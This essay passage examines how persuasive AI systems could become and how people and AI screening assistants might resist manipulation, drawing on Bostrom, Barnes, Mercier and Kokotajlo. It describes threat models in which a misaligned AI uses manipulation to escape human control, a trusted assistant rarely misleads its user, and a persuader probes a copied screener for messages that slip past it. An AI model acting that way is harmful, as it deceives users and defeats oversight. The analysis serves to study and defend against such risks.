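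The philosopher Nick Bostrom set a much higher bar in his book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of one chapter, he lists social manipulation among six "superpowers" that could help an AI take control of the world, along with hacking and strategic planning. The AI would use manipulation to escape human control and win support. But an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds what the rest of civilisation can do combined. Beating debating champions in a text chat falls far short of that, and the list does not imply that manipulation would come first. The summary also reports an objection by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power, since elephants have far bigger brains than mice but don't rule over them.

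The opposite view is that persuasion runs into limits that better arguments don't remove. Barnes reviewed much of the evidence for this view, including that political canvassing seemed to have small effects and that only about 5 percent of Americans switched their leaning between the two main parties from 2011 to 2017. Chatbots have since moved opinions by 13 points in a quarter of an hour, which weakens the argument from canvassing, but only 1.9 points of that shift remained months later, which strengthens it again.

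Barnes argued that a persuader can overcome fading if it wins enough trust that the person comes back before the effect wears off. If the chatbots' effect faded at a steady rate over about seven and a half months, it lost between a fifth and a quarter of its strength each month, so a monthly conversation would have to restore only about 3 points out of 13. The effect probably fades faster than that at first, and later conversations may achieve less than the first one did. Still, fading is a weak defence against a persuader that people talk to every day.

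Attention is the stronger limit. AI removes the shortage of skilled persuaders, but each listener still has the same number of hours, and rival campaigns compete for them. This limit doesn't apply to a companion or an assistant that people choose to spend time with, which is why Barnes's scenarios rely on them.

### Why people may be hard to persuade

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks people are not naturally gullible, so he rejects the picture of a race between persuaders and the public, in which anyone who gets past people's learned defences wins. In Reason's *People Are Less Gullible Than You Think*, he compares human communication with diet. A koala eats only eucalyptus leaves and needs little caution, while an omnivore tries almost anything and must watch for poison. In the same way, people became open to many kinds of messages only because they also became careful about whom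 and what to believe. If their more sophisticated judgement fails, he expects them to fall back on the older habit of ignoring messages and become more stubborn.

On this view, people would mostly be indifferent to a persuader even if it developed new techniques faster than they learned to recognise them. Mercier (2017) reviewed religious missions, propaganda, political campaigns and advertising, and concluded that they are generally not very effective at changing minds, least of all when the new belief would lead people to act to their own disadvantage. Mercier's evidence also includes the American prisoners whose supposed brainwashing caused alarm in McGuire's day. Of about 4,400 captured soldiers, 23 (half a percent) chose China over returning home, and he thinks even these mostly feared punishment there for collaborating in the camps.

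The evidence that people fall back on stubbornness is weaker than the evidence that mass persuasion is hard. In experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, people read statements about invented or foreign words, such as "a ghoren is a jug", and learned a second later whether each was true. When a task distracted them at that moment, they later tended to remember false statements as true. Mercier replies that nobody has a reason to doubt a statement about a ghoren, and that people reject "soft soap is edible" at once. His reply works for claims people know something about. But Campbell and Kirmani's busy customers and Wood and Quinn's distracted participants became less guarded, not more stubborn. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of Mercier's *Not Born Yesterday* agrees that people resist new ideas by default, but argues that he underestimates how well self-interested deception can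 work.

In a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Mercier said he saw no need to worry about AI persuasion, though he admitted that he knew little about language models. But part of his own account gives some reason to worry. He said people are sceptical because they receive many messages from unknown sources and can't argue back, whereas they change their minds when friends and colleagues, who can answer objections, give them good reasons. A chatbot can answer objections too, so people may consider its arguments when they would dismiss an advert's.

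The chatbot results only partly fit his account. Most of the change in opinion disappeared within months, as one might expect of beliefs that people hold lightly. But false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, so people were not very vigilant about facts they couldn't check during the conversation. The charity experiment provides little evidence about actions that require a large sacrifice, because people gave only pennies from a £1 bonus.

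### Distrust that needs no recognition

People can protect themselves from manipulation without recognising it if they refuse a whole class of messages, for example by hanging up on every stranger who asks for money. This works even if the persuader changes techniques, and it works equally well against a private conversation or a three-day campaign.

Whether such a rule is worth its cost depends on what people give up. Let p be the share of messages in the class that are manipulative, L the loss from accepting one of those, and G the gain from accepting a sound one. Refusing everything pays if:

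L/G > (1 − p)/p

If one message in 20 is manipulative, ignoring them all makes sense only if a manipulative message does more than 19 times as much harm as an honest one does good. It clearly makes sense to ignore calls from strangers who want an immediate bank transfer, because most are probably fraudulent and an honest caller can wait. It probably doesn't make sense to ignore a chatbot's answers to medical questions, at least for a person who has nobody else to ask.

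Mercier thinks wrongly rejecting accurate information is already the bigger problem. He points out that people who refuse vaccines or believe an election was stolen have usually heard the facts and rejected them. General distrust of chatbots would also have made people reject the ones that talked them out of conspiracy theories.

Distrust also makes it harder to learn whom to trust. Harkness (2020), in a review of Mercier's book, describes experiments by the social scientist Toshio Yamagishi in which the most trusting participants were also the best at judging who deserved trust. This doesn't prove that trusting improves judgement, since good judges may trust more because it is safer for them. But it plausibly does, because, as Mercier told Upworthy Science's *In The Fake News Era, Are We Too Gullible?*, someone who wrongly withholds trust loses the other person's help and the chance to find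 out who is trustworthy.

A manipulator may even want people to distrust everything. Mercier's interviewer listed spam, or so much junk that people give up trying to find out what is true, as one kind of AI persuasion. A remark that Kokotajlo quotes suggests that people who are afraid to take arguments at face value would instead go by whether the speaker seems friendly and belongs to their group. Barnes expected language models to be good at imitating these signs.

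Distrust does not protect people from a persuader they trust. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that people wrongly picture an AI persuader as a salesman, that believing the AI will usually be in the user's interest, and that the difficulty lies in noticing the rare occasion when something is wrong. Barnes's assistant shows how this could happen. It is right about trains, recipes and tax forms, where its user would soon discover any mistake, so she also believes what it says about a referendum, even though she never finds out whether that is true. She is being sensible by Mercier's own standards. He writes that changing people's minds takes long-maintained trust, demonstrated expertise and sound arguments, and the assistant has the first two and can appear to have the third.

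She could check some of the answers she would normally take on trust. If the assistant misled her in one such answer out of 50, she would have a 64 percent chance of catching it at least once by checking 50 at random. If it misled her in one out of 1,000, the chance would be about 5 percent, and if she did find a misleading answer, she would probably think it was an honest mistake.

### Assistants that screen messages

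An AI assistant could read messages for its user and flag or remove the manipulative ones. It could check 37 claims while the user was still reading the first. It could also restore the advantage that companies get from phishing reports, because a technique discovered in one person's conversation could be added to every user's list the same day. In the model, a persuader would gain almost nothing by changing techniques if the screener were fast enough. If half the population used a screener that removed 60 percent of any technique's effect, the persuader would keep 70 percent of its overall effect, about as little as it keeps once people's awareness has settled.

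Barnes preferred this approach over teaching people critical thinking, which she doubted would keep up with stronger AI. But the detectors tested so far have had uneven results. AI Watchdog caught crude manipulation, while Smith and colleagues' model failed on subtler kinds. A screener can also be an easier target than a person. Kokotajlo points out that someone who steals a copy of an AI can try inputs on it until one works, which nobody can do with a person. A persuader with a copy of a popular screener could search for messages that get past it, and a message that did would get through to all of its users.

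The user needs a screener that she trusts and that deserves her trust. Barnes worried about how companies would train it. It is easy to ask people whether an answer convinced them, but finding out whether it was correct may take an expert. A company that relies on its customers' ratings will tend to produce an assistant that tells them what they want to hear. Such an assistant would let through manipulation they agree with and block honest arguments they disagree with. On moral and political questions there may be no expert to ask. A reader commenting on Barnes's essay made this point about philosophy, where people can say whether an argument persuaded them but have no agreed way to tell whether it is right.

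People on both sides of a dispute also have to accept the same screeners, or at least the same standards for them. Otherwise each group will use one that shields it from the other, which is the isolation Barnes feared. She criticised Facebook's fact-checking because the company labelled the idea that COVID-19 came from a laboratory as a conspiracy theory and removed posts about it. In her hopeful scenario, independent groups write standards of truthfulness, industry bodies or governments enforce them, and certified assistants report what different sides say when the answer is uncertain. In her gloomier scenarios, governments use the same power to decide what assistants tell people about contested issues.

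Barnes thought that truthful assistants could protect people who adopted them before powerful persuasion became common. Afterwards, whoever controlled the persuasive systems could talk people into the wrong screener, and those people would have no trusted way to find out. Outside auditors could test screeners with known manipulation, including true but one-sided messages like the pension adviser's. A user could also run a second screener from another company, so a persuader would have to get past both, but two systems trained on much the same text may miss the same things.
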